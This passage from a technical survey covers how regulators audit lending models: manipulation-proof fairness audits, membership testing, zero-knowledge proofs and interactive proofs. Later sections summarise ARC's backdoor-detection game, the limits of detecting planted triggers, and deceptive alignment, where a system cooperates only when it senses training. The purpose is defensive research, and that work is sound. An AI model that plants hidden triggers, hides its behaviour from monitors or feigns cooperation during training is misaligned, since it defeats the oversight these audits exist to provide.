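Small dictionaries have small diameters because they refuse almost everyone. But if group membership is one of the features, a linear rule can approve all of one group and none of the other, so the diameter for linear rules starts at 2 and shrinks only as the audit collects answers. The answers reduce it because the class is small enough for one random sample to estimate the gap of every model in it at once. A replacement model that gives the same answers to the audit has the same observed gap as the original, so its true gap must also be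 close to the regulator's estimate.

For example, the lender might declare a linear rule with 21 numbers (20 weights and a cut-off), each stored in eight bits. The class has at most 2¹⁶⁸ members. Hoeffding's formula gives a guarantee to within 0.02 for all of them with about 604,000 random applicants per group, compared with 22,000 for a single fixed model. The larger figure is conservative. It doesn't depend on how many different applicants are possible, whereas the unrestricted class always requires querying 98% of them.

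### Experiments on tabular data

Godinot and colleagues tested the connection with capacity on three datasets: 395 records of students' exam results, 6,172 from COMPAS and 22,268 from the census income data. They used about 500 model classes, each a different setting of a linear model, perceptron, decision tree or boosted trees. Each audit queried a random 10% of the records, and they averaged the diameter over 15 audits.

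The diameter increased with capacity on all three datasets. On the student and census data, it came close to 2 for the highest-capacity classes. The increase was smaller on COMPAS, where no class could fit random labels well. Linear models and perceptrons had very low diameters on COMPAS and the census data, whatever their settings.

On the student data, however, linear models were also hard to audit. Auditing a tenth of the 395 records gives only about 40 answers, which many different linear rules could match. The census audits had more than 2,200 answers to constrain a rule on ten features. A linear model is therefore simple enough for a lasting guarantee only if the audit is large compared with the number of features.

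The experiments also give some idea of how much capability is lost. On COMPAS and the census data, the classes that predicted new cases best had fairly low capacity and diameters near zero, so a company that wants accurate predictions might lose nothing by declaring such a class. The results on the student data were less clear. But a regulator can't count on companies to keep capacity low for the sake of accuracy, because in most cases the most accurate class in a family beat the hardest one to audit by less than one percentage point. The exceptions were trees and linear models on the student data.

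All these audits used random queries, so the results don't show how much an auditor could gain by choosing the queries deliberately. For classes of intermediate capacity, the diameter varied noticeably from one random audit to the next, which suggests that better choices exist. The experiments also covered only four kinds of model on tabular data.

Godinot and colleagues cite Yan and Zhang for a VC dimension of 1,600 above which models are highly manipulable, but 1,600 is only a condition in a theorem about estimating the current model's gap, with no later change of model. For classes with a VC dimension *d* of at least 1,600 and errors ε of at most 1/40, the theorem states that an auditor with a budget below the order of min(*d*, 1/ε²) will, for some population and some model in the class, misestimate the gap by more than ε with probability above 1/8. The number is not a practical threshold,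 and a class with a VC dimension of 1,500 may be just as hard to audit.

### Updates that keep the property

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that manipulation-proofness is too restrictive. In their view, the audited answers end up determining almost the whole model, so a company that has to keep to them can hardly change anything. Yet a lender may have good reasons to replace a linear rule with a neural network when markets become volatile, or to replace a network with a rule that people can read. (The version in the proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics held in May 2026, has the title *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates*.)

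In this set-up, the company declares the class its next model will come from, and the auditor doesn't need to know the class of the current one. The auditor receives randomly drawn applicants with the current model's decisions, estimates the gap, and searches the new class for models with the same gap. A class is weakly auditable if the auditor can reliably find one such model, to within ε. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can find all of them and include no others.

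Manipulation-proofness covers any consistent model the company picks from the declared class, whereas this guarantee requires the company to pick a model the auditor has approved. The update also preserves the gap, so an unfair lender remains as unfair as before.

To measure how many samples this takes, Ajarra and Basu define the SP dimension (for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity). It resembles the VC dimension, but counts labellings as one if they produce the same gap between the groups' rates of positive labels. For instance, a straight line can label some sets of three points in all eight ways. If two of the points belong to one group and the third to the other, the eight labellings produce only five different gaps: −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1. The SP dimension is therefore log₂ 5, or about 2.3, compared with a VC dimension of 3. According to their theorem, weak auditing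 needs at least on the order of SP dimension/ε² samples, and that many are enough up to logarithmic factors. For a finite class, the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

They also claim that no class with an infinite VC dimension is auditable, even weakly. The proof relies on a lemma that the largest set a class can label in every possible way must include members of both groups. The lemma is false in Yan and Zhang's example, where every model refuses the only member of group B, so the largest such set is all of group A.

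The claim about weak auditing is also wrong in itself. Suppose the new class contains every possible rule and incomes vary continuously. The auditor can estimate the current gap, then propose a rule that refuses everyone in the less favoured group and approves members of the other group above an income cut-off that produces the same gap. No lender would want this rule, but weak auditability requires only a matching gap. Finding the cut-off takes a moderate random sample of incomes, and its size doesn't depend on the capacity of the full class, so the example conflicts with the lower bound too.

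Strong auditing is difficult for rich classes. An auditor who knows the population only through a sample can't calculate the gaps of all the candidates, because many of them differ mainly in how they treat applicants outside the sample. There may also be infinitely many candidates. Ajarra and Basu therefore draw a finite number at random and estimate what share preserve the gap.

In the experiments, the current model was a logistic regression on COMPAS or student data, and the candidate updates were small neural networks or random forests (collections of decision trees that vote). With 1,000 labelled applicants, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student data. In one experiment 7.5% of the candidates changed the gap by no more than the tolerance, and in another 12.5% did.

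### Auditing again, or keeping the model fixed

A regulator that can repeat the audit may not need a restricted class. In the million-leaf example, the 1,028,000 queries needed for a lasting guarantee would be enough for 23 new audits of 44,000 queries each, and these work for any model. Auditing every day adds little time to each audit. To be 95% sure that all 365 daily estimates in a year are within 0.02, the regulator needs about 51,000 applicants per group each day, instead of 22,000 for a single audit. At a millisecond per query, a daily audit takes less than two minutes.

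Repeated audits need fresh random applicants each time, and an unfair model can operate between audits. The comparison also changes if each query takes a lot of work, for example because a person has to prepare a realistic application.

Another option is to fix the model version. If the company can't change the model, an accurate estimate stays accurate for the same population, and the regulator doesn't need to know the class. The regulator does need evidence that the model in use is the one it audited. A cryptographic commitment (a published fingerprint that in practice fits only one model) can help provide it. But the company can't improve the model until the next audit, and the model's gap can still change when different people start to apply.

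Auditors can also use what they know about the task. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study a company that may give the auditor different answers from those it gives users. The auditor has a set of cases with known correct answers, and suspects this if the company's answers contain more errors than a plausible model would make. They show that this check guarantees nothing if the company knows the auditor's criterion for a plausible model. If the data are private, the auditor can calculate the probability of detection in advance by assuming that all plausible models are equally likely. This probability depends on the number of queries, the error threshold and how unequal the groups' outcomes are in the auditor's own data, and it is zero if those outcomes are equal.

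Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then measured how large a misstatement of the gap the check could miss, using between 100 and 5,000 cases. When the task was to recognise smiles in photographs, the undetectable misstatement shrank towards zero as the number of cases grew. Models predict smiles accurately, which allowed a strict threshold. In the other settings, some undetectable misstatement remained. On employment data it remained for both logistic regression and boosted trees, so using a simpler model didn't solve the problem.

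This method addresses false answers during an audit but not later changes to the model, for which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call for continuous or adaptive auditing. It therefore complements repeated audits but can't replace them. Godinot and colleagues conclude more generally from their results that regulators should have more than black-box access or should require companies to supply certificates that take little effort to check.

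For a property like the parity gap, which is easy to estimate with random queries, repeated audits will often be less of a burden than a restriction on the model class. The restriction also creates recurring work. Its guarantee covers only replacements from the declared class, so someone has to establish that each new model belongs to it. A regulator with enough access to do that could usually run a fresh audit of the new model at the same time. A restricted class is more attractive when queries are expensive, or when the company changes its model too often for the regulator to keep up and some technical barrier keeps every version within the class.

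## Establishing that a model belongs to a simple class

A regulator who relies on a restricted class has to know that the lender's model belongs to it. The lender's word is weak evidence, because a lender with something to hide could declare a linear rule and run something else. How much work it takes to check depends mostly on what the regulator can see.

### Testing membership with queries

Black-box queries can't confirm exactly that a model belongs to a class. A model might follow a linear rule for every possible applicant except one, and the regulator would have to find that applicant among 1,048,576. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, therefore has a weaker goal. (Here "property" means membership of the class, not a quantity such as the parity gap.) A tester must have at least a 2/3 probability of accepting any model in the class, and at least a 2/3 probability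 of rejecting any model that differs from every member of the class on more than a share ε of inputs. It may accept or reject models in between. Running the test several times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron connected property testing with machine learning in 1998 and asked for which classes testing membership takes less data than learning the model. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020) returned to this question in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*.

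Suppose all possible applicants are equally common, and the lender claims that only three of the 20 yes-or-no features affect its decisions. The regulator invents two random applicants and submits both. If the decisions differ, it runs a binary search over the answers on which the applicants differ, which finds one feature that matters within five more queries. It then repeats the test with new pairs, giving both applicants the same answers on the features already found and choosing the other answers at random. Finding a fourth feature that matters proves the claim false.

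If the model differs from every three-feature rule on more than 1% of applicants, each pair has at least a 1% chance of exposing another feature until the regulator has found four. About 775 pairs are enough to expose four features with 95% probability. Including the searches, the test takes about 1,570 queries, and a truthful lender always passes it.

By then the regulator knows almost the whole model. Three features allow only eight kinds of applicant, and nine random queries for each kind will almost certainly reveal the usual decision. If group membership is one of the 20 features, this gives the parity gap to within 0.02, after about 1,650 queries in all. Random sampling takes about 44,000 by Hoeffding's formula, or 9,500 by the normal approximation. So simplicity can save queries even when the regulator has to establish it first, because looking for exceptions takes far fewer queries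 than estimating an average to the same precision.

Researchers have worked out how the number of queries grows for many classes. The table assumes *n* yes-or-no features and equally likely inputs, and leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Testing for any of these classes also takes at least 1/ε queries.

| Class | Enough queries | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rules | a fixed power of 1/ε, for any *n* | 1/ε |
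| Rules on *k* features | *k*/ε | *k* |
| Decision trees of size *s* | *s*/ε | log *s* |
| Monotone rules | √*n*/ε² | almost √*n* |

*Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018) gives the figure for linear rules. For rules on *k* features, Bshouty and Haddad's *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) gives the more exact count *k* log *k* + *k*/ε. Chen, Chen and colleagues' *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* (2025) raised the minimum for monotone rules from about the cube root of *n* to almost its square root.

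The figure for trees comes from Bshouty's *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (2019). The tester's computing time grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Bshouty calls the number of queries almost optimal, but Blais and colleagues object that the best proven lower bound is only log *s*, so tests that use far fewer queries may exist.

None of these counts simply follows capacity. On 20 features, monotone rules have a VC dimension of 184,756, against 21 for linear rules, yet the number of queries needed to test monotonicity grows only with √*n*. A more extreme example, from Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, is the class of all rules that approve everyone with a guarantor and treat other applicants in any way. If having a guarantor is one of the 20 features, this class has a VC dimension of 524,288, yet the regulator can test membership to within 1% by taking about 300 random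 applicants and checking whether the lender refuses any who have a guarantor. But membership implies almost nothing about how the lender treats applicants without one.

### When the population is unknown

Real applicants are not spread evenly over all possible answers, and the regulator may not know their distribution. A distribution-free tester must work for any population, with ε measured as a share of that population.

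Blais and colleagues show that this can make testing require nearly as many examples as learning. For a fixed ε, learning a linear rule on *n* features takes a number of random examples proportional to *n*, and testing takes at least on the order of *n*/log *n*. For decision trees of size *k* on real-valued features, the minimum for testing is about *k*/log *k*. Rules on few features and monotone rules are exceptions, because the number of examples needed for testing grows as a smaller power of the VC dimension.

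Linear rules are difficult to test for. Suppose the lender tosses a coin for each type of applicant and treats everyone of that type alike. If the population contains only 21 types, and they are varied enough, some linear rule matches all the decisions, so the tester must accept. If it contains several hundred types, almost certainly no linear rule comes close, so the tester must reject. The tester can distinguish the two cases only by how often types recur in the sample. It therefore has to determine whether the population has few types or many, which takes nearly as many samples as there are types.

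Choosing the queries doesn't help much with linear rules. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that distribution-free testing also takes about *n* queries, up to logarithmic factors.

A regulator in this position might as well learn the model by fitting a linear rule to the lender's answers, then checking on fresh applicants that the copy agrees with the original. *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* notes that learning takes on the order of *n*/ε examples. For 20 features and an ε of 1%, that is about 2,000 examples, before constant factors. The check takes a few hundred more. The regulator can then use the approximate copy to calculate the parity gap or anything else that tolerates a 1% error. For a class with a VC dimension in the hundreds of thousands, the same approach would usually need too many examples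 to be practical.

### What a passing model may still do

A model that passes may still break the declared rule on a share ε of inputs, so the test can miss rare failures. For example, if a model follows a three-feature rule but has an added fault that affects one applicant in 50,000, the regulator has only about a 3% chance of encountering the fault in the 1,570-query test.

Making ε smaller removes the advantage of simple classes. Bshouty and Haddad found a second tester for rules on *k* features, which needs on the order of *k*2^*k* + 1/ε queries. For three features, *k*2^*k* is 24, so when ε is one in a million, the 1/ε term accounts for almost all the queries. No tester can avoid that term, so the regulator again needs millions of queries, as with random testing for rare failures.

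Models that seldom give a positive answer can pass the ordinary test too easily. A fraud detector that flags one transaction in 1,000 differs from the rule "flag nothing", which is itself linear, on only 0.1% of inputs. With ε at 1%, any such detector counts as close to linear, however complex it is. *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2025) studies a stricter test that measures exceptions as a share of the flagged inputs and gives the tester random flagged examples. For rules on few features, this takes hardly more work than the ordinary test. For linear rules, the number of queries and examples needed grows with the number of features, *n*, at least roughly as fast as log *n*. With 20 features log *n* is small, but the number of queries in the ordinary test does not grow with *n* at all.

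### Reading the file and proving that it is in use

White-box access avoids most of these difficulties. If the lender's file contains 20 weights and a cut-off, and the code only adds up the weighted features and compares the total with the cut-off, the model is linear for every applicant.

This kind of inspection can confirm that a model is simple only if the model is written in a simple form. A large neural network may happen to compute a linear rule, but its file would not make this obvious. The regulator also has to check where the 20 inputs come from, because the lender could use a second, complicated model to calculate one of them.

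The regulator also needs to know whether the lender makes its decisions with the inspected file. A cryptographic commitment ties the lender to one file. The lender combines the file with a long random number, runs both through a hash function and publishes the result, a short string of perhaps 256 bits. The random number stops outsiders from checking guesses about the weights against the string. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. The regulator can recompute the string from the file it inspected, but this doesn't show which model the lender uses on applicants.

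A zero-knowledge proof can provide that link. With each decision, the lender's computer sends a proof that the committed model, given this applicant's data, produces this decision. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. To create the proof, software rewrites the calculation as a list of equations, at least one for each multiplication, and proves that the lender knows numbers that satisfy all of them and match the commitment. A lender who can't break the cryptography has a negligible chance of passing off a decision that the committed model didn't produce.

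Often, the equations are public and only the weights are secret. If the equations describe a weighted sum of 20 features and a cut-off, the model is a linear rule whatever its weights. The proof then establishes that the model is exactly linear, without test queries and without showing the regulator the weights.

Creating a proof takes far more computation than making the decision, and the work grows with the number of steps in the calculation. A linear rule needs 20 multiplications per applicant, and ARC's 432-parameter network needs about 2,900. A network with a billion weights needs at least a billion multiplications if it uses each weight once. Comparisons add more equations because the software has to break numbers into binary digits.

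Small calculations are therefore easier to prove, but low capacity does not by itself make a proof easier. For the million-leaf tree, the lender can give each node a fingerprint that also covers the nodes below it, and publish the top node's fingerprint. A proof for one applicant then involves only the nodes on her path and the fingerprints of the nodes next to that path.

The lender can also prove the result of a whole audit, such as the parity gap on a list of applicants that the regulator picks after the lender commits to a model. For 44,000 applicants, the proof covers 880,000 multiplications with the linear rule and 44 trillion with the billion-weight network. If every later decision comes with a proof against the same commitment, the lender can't switch models unnoticed.

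### Is the model close to the best in its class?

A lender that replaces a complex model with a simple one may claim that its rule is about as accurate as any rule in the same class. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that an error rate of 15% may be excellent for one class and data source and very poor for another.

A random sample is enough to measure the rule's own error rate, but it is harder to show that no other rule in the class does much better. Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier (here the regulator) exchange messages with an untrusted prover (here the lender). An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier that its rule's error rate is within ε of the lowest in the class. A dishonest prover, even with unlimited computing power, must almost always fail to get a worse rule accepted.

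One simple class consists of the rules that predict repayment for everyone above some income cut-off. The lender's rule is wrong for 20% of past borrowers, and the lender wants to show that no cut-off does much better. It names two incomes, *a* and *b*, with *a* no higher than *b*, and claims that 10% of all borrowers earned less than *a* and repaid, while another 10% earned at least *b* and defaulted. A cut-off below *a* wrongly predicts repayment for all those defaulters, and a cut-off at or above *a* wrongly predicts default for all those repayers. Every rule in the class therefore has an error rate of at least 10%, and the regulator only has to check the two shares on a random sample.

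Such a certificate always exists for half the lowest possible error rate, but not always for a higher rate. The lender can therefore prove that its rule is wrong at most about twice as often as the best one.

For a single cut-off, the regulator could have learned the best rule itself from about as many examples as verification takes. Verification needs far fewer examples than learning when there are many cut-offs, such as one for each of *d* postcodes. This class has a VC dimension of *d*, and learning it takes a number of examples proportional to *d*. To verify, the lender sends one certificate per postcode, and the regulator tests whether the errors as a whole are distributed as the lender claims, instead of checking each certificate separately. This takes only about √*d* examples. With 10,000 postcodes, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000, before constant and logarithmic factors.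 Without the lender's help, even estimating the lowest possible error rate takes nearly *d* examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which a prover hardly helps. There are about *d*² possible inputs, and the class is a random collection of rules that each answer "yes" on exactly half of them. Suppose the correct answer is always "yes". Each rule is then wrong on half the inputs, and the best rule is the one whose wrong half occurs least often in the population. To recognise it, the verifier has to learn a good deal about which inputs are common, which takes on the order of *d* examples. Finding the best rule without a prover takes the same number, up to logarithmic factors.

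So two classes with similar capacity can differ greatly in how hard such a claim is to check. Capacity still sets a minimum, though. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites a result by Mutreja and Shafer that verification for an unknown population takes at least on the order of √*d*/ε² examples. The paper's own method reaches this minimum for rules that approve incomes inside any of *k* intervals. For rules made of *k* separate rectangles in several dimensions, the number of examples grows with *k*^(6/7), which is fewer than learning requires when *k* is very large. But the bound also includes a power of log *k* and a high power of 1/ε, so it doesn't guarantee that verification needs fewer examples than learning at ordinary sizes.

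Other protocols are for a verifier who has only random examples and a prover who can query any input. The verifier asks the prover for the answers it needs, and mixes in questions whose answers it already knows from its own examples, to catch a prover who lies often. Goldwasser and colleagues use this method for a broad family of functions that includes decision trees, when all inputs are equally likely. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to rules that depend on only *k* features, for which the verifier needs on the order of 2^*k* random examples, regardless of how many other features there are. But *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (Caro, Eisert and colleagues, 2024) identified many settings, mostly in quantum learning, in which a verifier with little memory or weak access to data gains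 nothing from exchanging non-quantum messages with an untrusted prover.

A regulator may instead want to know whether a simple rule predicts better or worse than a particular complex model. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives the verifier two competing provers, at least one of which is honest. The provers help the verifier draw random inputs on which the two models disagree, and each reports what it claims are the correct answers. If their reports conflict, the verifier looks up one disputed answer and learns which prover lied. When all inputs are equally common, a single look-up is enough to choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one.

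The verifier does little work even if both models are very complicated. The provers' work, however, can grow exponentially with the number of features. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no general method avoids this, even if everyone can read both models. For models that depend on only a few features, they describe a protocol in which the provers use that knowledge to work efficiently.

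## Finding rare hidden behaviour in a model that can be inspected

A regulator who can open the lender's file can confirm that it holds a linear rule. A more complicated model may treat a few applicants differently from the rest, and neither random tests nor inspecting the file will easily reveal these exceptions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), written at ARC, examines whether low capacity makes such exceptions easier to detect. It models this as a game between an attacker, who plants an exception (a backdoor) in a model, and a defender, who must recognise the input that activates it (the trigger).

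### The game

In the lender's terms, the game has four moves:

1. The attacker chooses a population of applicants and an original model from the class.
2. Chance selects one applicant from that population as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second model from the same class. It must reverse the original's decision on the trigger, and it may disagree with the original on no more than a share ε of the population.
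4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives the original model with a random applicant, or the second model with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees every parameter of the model it receives, knows ε, and can run the model on as many random applicants as it likes. It never sees the other model. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. If no model meets the conditions of the third move, the attacker loses the rounds in which the defender would have received such a model. The defender's confidence is its chance of winning, which is at least 50% because the defender can win half the rounds by guessing.

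Income cut-offs, the class with a VC dimension of 1, show how low capacity can help. Suppose the original model approves incomes above 30,000 and the trigger is an applicant who earns 45,000. To refuse her, the attacker has to raise the cut-off to her income, which also refuses everyone in between. If those people make up more than a share ε of the population, the attacker isn't allowed to make this change. Only the applicants closest to the cut-off can serve as triggers, at most a share ε on each side. With ε at 1%, the attacker fails at least 98% of the time.

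An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick someone who earns just over 30,000, so Christiano and colleagues have the trigger chosen at random. They also make the attacker commit to the original model before seeing the trigger. Suppose each rule in the class approves exactly one applicant, which also gives a VC dimension of 1. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an original that approves only the trigger, and a second model that approves only some other random applicant. Whichever model the defender received, it would almost always get a rule that approves one random applicant, together with a different random applicant. It could do no better than guess, even though the two models disagree on only two applicants. When the attacker has to choose the original first, the second model must approve the trigger and nobody else, and the defender can spot this immediately.

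### Capacity sets the limit

For a class with VC dimension *d*, and a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

1 − *c* · *d* · ε,

or ½ if that is larger. The constant *c* varies with the class. According to the proof, the best confidence is at least 1 − 15*d*ε and at most 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε, except that it never falls below ½. Detection is therefore reliable only if the exceptions are much rarer than one in *d*.

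The detector predicts what the original model would have decided and compares that with the decision of the model being inspected. It uses a learning method from the 1990s that takes *m* − 1 random examples with their labels and predicts the label of one more, with an error rate of at most *d*/*m*. The labels have to come from the model being inspected, which may be the altered one. A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate but is also more likely to include an applicant on whom the two models disagree. Setting *m* to about 1/(5ε) keeps that risk below one in five. The detector repeats the prediction with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions contradict the model's actual decision.

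Linear rules on the lender's 20 features have a VC dimension of 21. If an exception affects one applicant in a million, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 15 × 21 × 0.000001, or about 0.03%, where 15 is the constant from the proof. Each vote needs about 200,000 random applicants. With 2,000 votes, the risk that bad samples spoil the majority adds about 0.002%. The detector therefore runs the model 400 million times, compared with 3 million for random testing, but it needs only the model's outputs, and nobody has to judge whether they are right.

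The confidence figure assumes that half of all cases are triggers. In real use, triggers might be one case in a million, while the proof allows false alarms for up to 210 ordinary applicants per million. Nearly every alarm could then be false, but a person could still check a couple of hundred flagged cases much more easily than a million applicants.

For the million-leaf tree and the same ε, the upper bound falls below ½, so no detector can guarantee better than a coin toss, even if it can follow each applicant's path through the tree. That class of trees includes every pattern of decisions, and none looks more altered than another.

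### What a defender can compute

The voting detector's learning method takes exponential time, so the theorem establishes when detection is possible with unlimited computing time, which a regulator would not have. Christiano and colleagues show that any fast learning method for the class can replace this method if ε is small enough. Efficiently learnable classes, such as linear rules, are therefore also efficiently defendable.

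The reverse does not hold. In one of their examples, each model is a random-looking function with a single listed exception. No fast method can learn these functions from samples, but a defender only has to check whether the input is the listed exception. They acknowledge that this example is contrived.

Small decision trees are a more natural case. If all inputs are equally common, the defender can follow the applicant's path through the tree and flag it if it is unusually long. Suppose the lender's tree has 50 leaves, and the attacker wants to change the decision for just one of the 1,048,576 possible applicants. Singling her out takes all 20 yes-or-no questions. If the original tree decides her case after nine questions, the altered tree must ask her at least the other eleven, or some other applicant would follow the same path as her in both trees and have their decision changed too. A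 defender who flags every path of ten or more questions will catch the change.

Ordinary applicants seldom set off this alarm. A leaf ten or more questions deep receives at most one applicant in 1,024, so 50 such leaves would receive no more than 4.9% of applicants. The same limit applies to the chance that the trigger already had a long path in the original tree. The check takes no test queries and no more time than the decision itself. But exceptions must be very rare. For a tree with *s* leaves and a confidence of 1 − δ, the proof requires ε to be below δ²/*s*². The voting detector's limit is roughly inversely proportional to *s* rather than *s*².

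For general programs, no fast detector exists in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues study Boolean circuits, networks of *and*, *or* and *not* gates, whose size is polynomial in the number of inputs. A model's size in bits limits its capacity, so a defender with unlimited computing power could catch a sufficiently rare exception in such a circuit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, though, no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, even with every parameter in view. It is an open question whether circuits with only a few layers of gates are efficiently defendable.

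### Large networks with regular behaviour

A neural network with a billion weights belongs to a class whose VC dimension is at least of the order of a billion. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee unless exceptions are much rarer than one in a billion. But the theorem covers the worst case, where the original model is as irregular as the class permits, and training usually produces something more orderly. The kind of network that can memorise random labels also predicts well on new data when trained on correct labels, which would be hard to explain if it had learned something arbitrary.

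An appendix by Christiano and colleagues contains a second detector that can take advantage of this. It draws one model at random from those that resemble the model in hand, favouring the closest, and compares the two models' decisions on the input. Its error depends on how much weight the detector gave the original model's behaviour in advance, before seeing any model. If *b* bits are enough to specify that behaviour, in a code fixed beforehand, the inequalities in the appendix imply a chance of error of at most about

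3.8 · *b* · ε.

Description length thus replaces the VC dimension. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million bits specify what the billion-weight network does. For exceptions that affect one input in a billion, the chance of error is then at most 3.8%, whereas the bound based on VC dimension is useless. Only the original model has to be regular, so the attacker can make the altered one as strange as they like. The defender can test whether the bound is useful in a particular case by measuring how often similar models disagree with the one they have.

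For a large network, the defender would have to approximate the random draw, perhaps by making small random changes to the weights, and the guarantee doesn't cover such approximations. It is also uncertain how many bits it takes to describe a trained network's behaviour. The result gives a reason to think capacity overstates the difficulty, but it doesn't provide a figure for any actual network.

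The random trigger is a more serious obstacle. ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system would learn to cooperate only when it notices signs of training. Training itself would produce this behaviour, and nobody would choose its trigger at random. A detector that relearns the model from the model's outputs might relearn the deception too.

Christiano and colleagues therefore see more promise in methods that examine how a model arrives at its answer, as the check on path length does. They have few examples of such methods, and obvious candidates can fail. For instance, a defender who checks a formula for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs can miss an exception. One formula has an exception on just one input, yet each of its gates receives every combination at least an eighth of the time.

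### Calculating a failure rate from the weights

ARC's later work has a different aim, which is to calculate from a model's parameters how often it will fail. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an idealised example of the possible savings. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. An auditor who knows about the three events can estimate each probability from about a million inputs and multiply the results. (A million inputs would contain only one such event on average, so a reasonably precise answer would take more like 30 million.)

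This all depends on independence, the assumption that failed when Knight and Leveson compared separately written programs. ARC wants to derive facts like independence from the model's structure instead of assuming them. It calls an estimate "mechanistic" if the estimate doesn't rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks with random weights, whose inputs follow a bell curve. For example, many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the number arriving at one such unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas estimating it to within 1% by sampling would take about 21,000 trials.

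To handle a whole network, Wu and colleagues describe the activity in each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs. At each layer it calculates how the weights combine the cumulants, then uses a polynomial approximation to estimate how the units' response changes them. It ends with the average output, without having run the network on any input.

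The method suits wide networks because each unit adds up many small, weakly related contributions, and such sums stay close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues prove that, for units with polynomial responses, a fixed number of layers and sufficiently strict accuracy, the calculation is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

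The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a number inside the network exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the typical error was less than 30%. A set of 5,695 random samples would contain no such event 99% of the time, and matching that accuracy by sampling would take more than 6 million samples. Their method outperformed the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

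Here, a larger network is easier to analyse if the extra size comes from width. The simplicity that matters is a lack of hidden structure in the weights, not small size. Training creates such structure, which can make some of the high-order dependencies that the algorithm leaves out important. ARC's algorithm works on random networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters, but the trained networks that ARC published as a challenge have at most 1,408.

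Deep networks are hard for these methods even when untrained. In 2026, ARC launched a contest to improve on its algorithms, open to any method. The first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 units. The most informative account is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's digest compiled with the help of a language model. According to the digest, one new mechanistic estimator reduced the squared error of the third-order cumulant method by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of a well-spaced set of test inputs. A hybrid method did better. It calculated through the first nine layers and used the result to correct a sampled average, which reduced the error by about 18%. These entries estimated averages rather than the probability of rare events.

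The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width. That ratio fell from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, the same ratio as in their successful experiments with four layers. The second phase should therefore have favoured mechanistic methods much more than the first.

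The evidence is less encouraging for trained language models. The slides for *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* describe an earlier ARC method for estimating how often a model will produce a particular rare word. A language model gives every possible next word a score. The method records these scores for, say, 1,000 random inputs and splits each set of scores into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part and counts how many of the million combinations give the rare word the highest score. This works only if the two parts vary independently.

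Hilton (2025) reported in *Low probability estimation* that, on small language models with one to four layers, methods of this kind did better than plain sampling but worse than the best black-box methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by sampling a model's internal activity instead of its inputs.

ARC is relying on a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, to beat sampling on trained networks. According to this conjecture, every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its list of parameters, that allows a mechanistic estimate to be at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. ARC expects to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. An algorithm would use the explanation, which might be as unreadable as the network.

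Even if the conjecture is true, the explanation may be hard to find. In a 2026 overview, one of ARC's researchers proposes recording structure as training creates it, because a finished network could be obfuscated. An auditor who arrives after training may therefore be too late, even with full access to the weights. The auditor also needs a good description of the inputs the model will receive in use, which can only come from data. The researcher concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of extracting structure and using it in an estimate. ARC would accept a method that uses as much computing to find the explanation as to train the network. If the plan works within that limit, it would double the developer's bill without restricting the form of the model.

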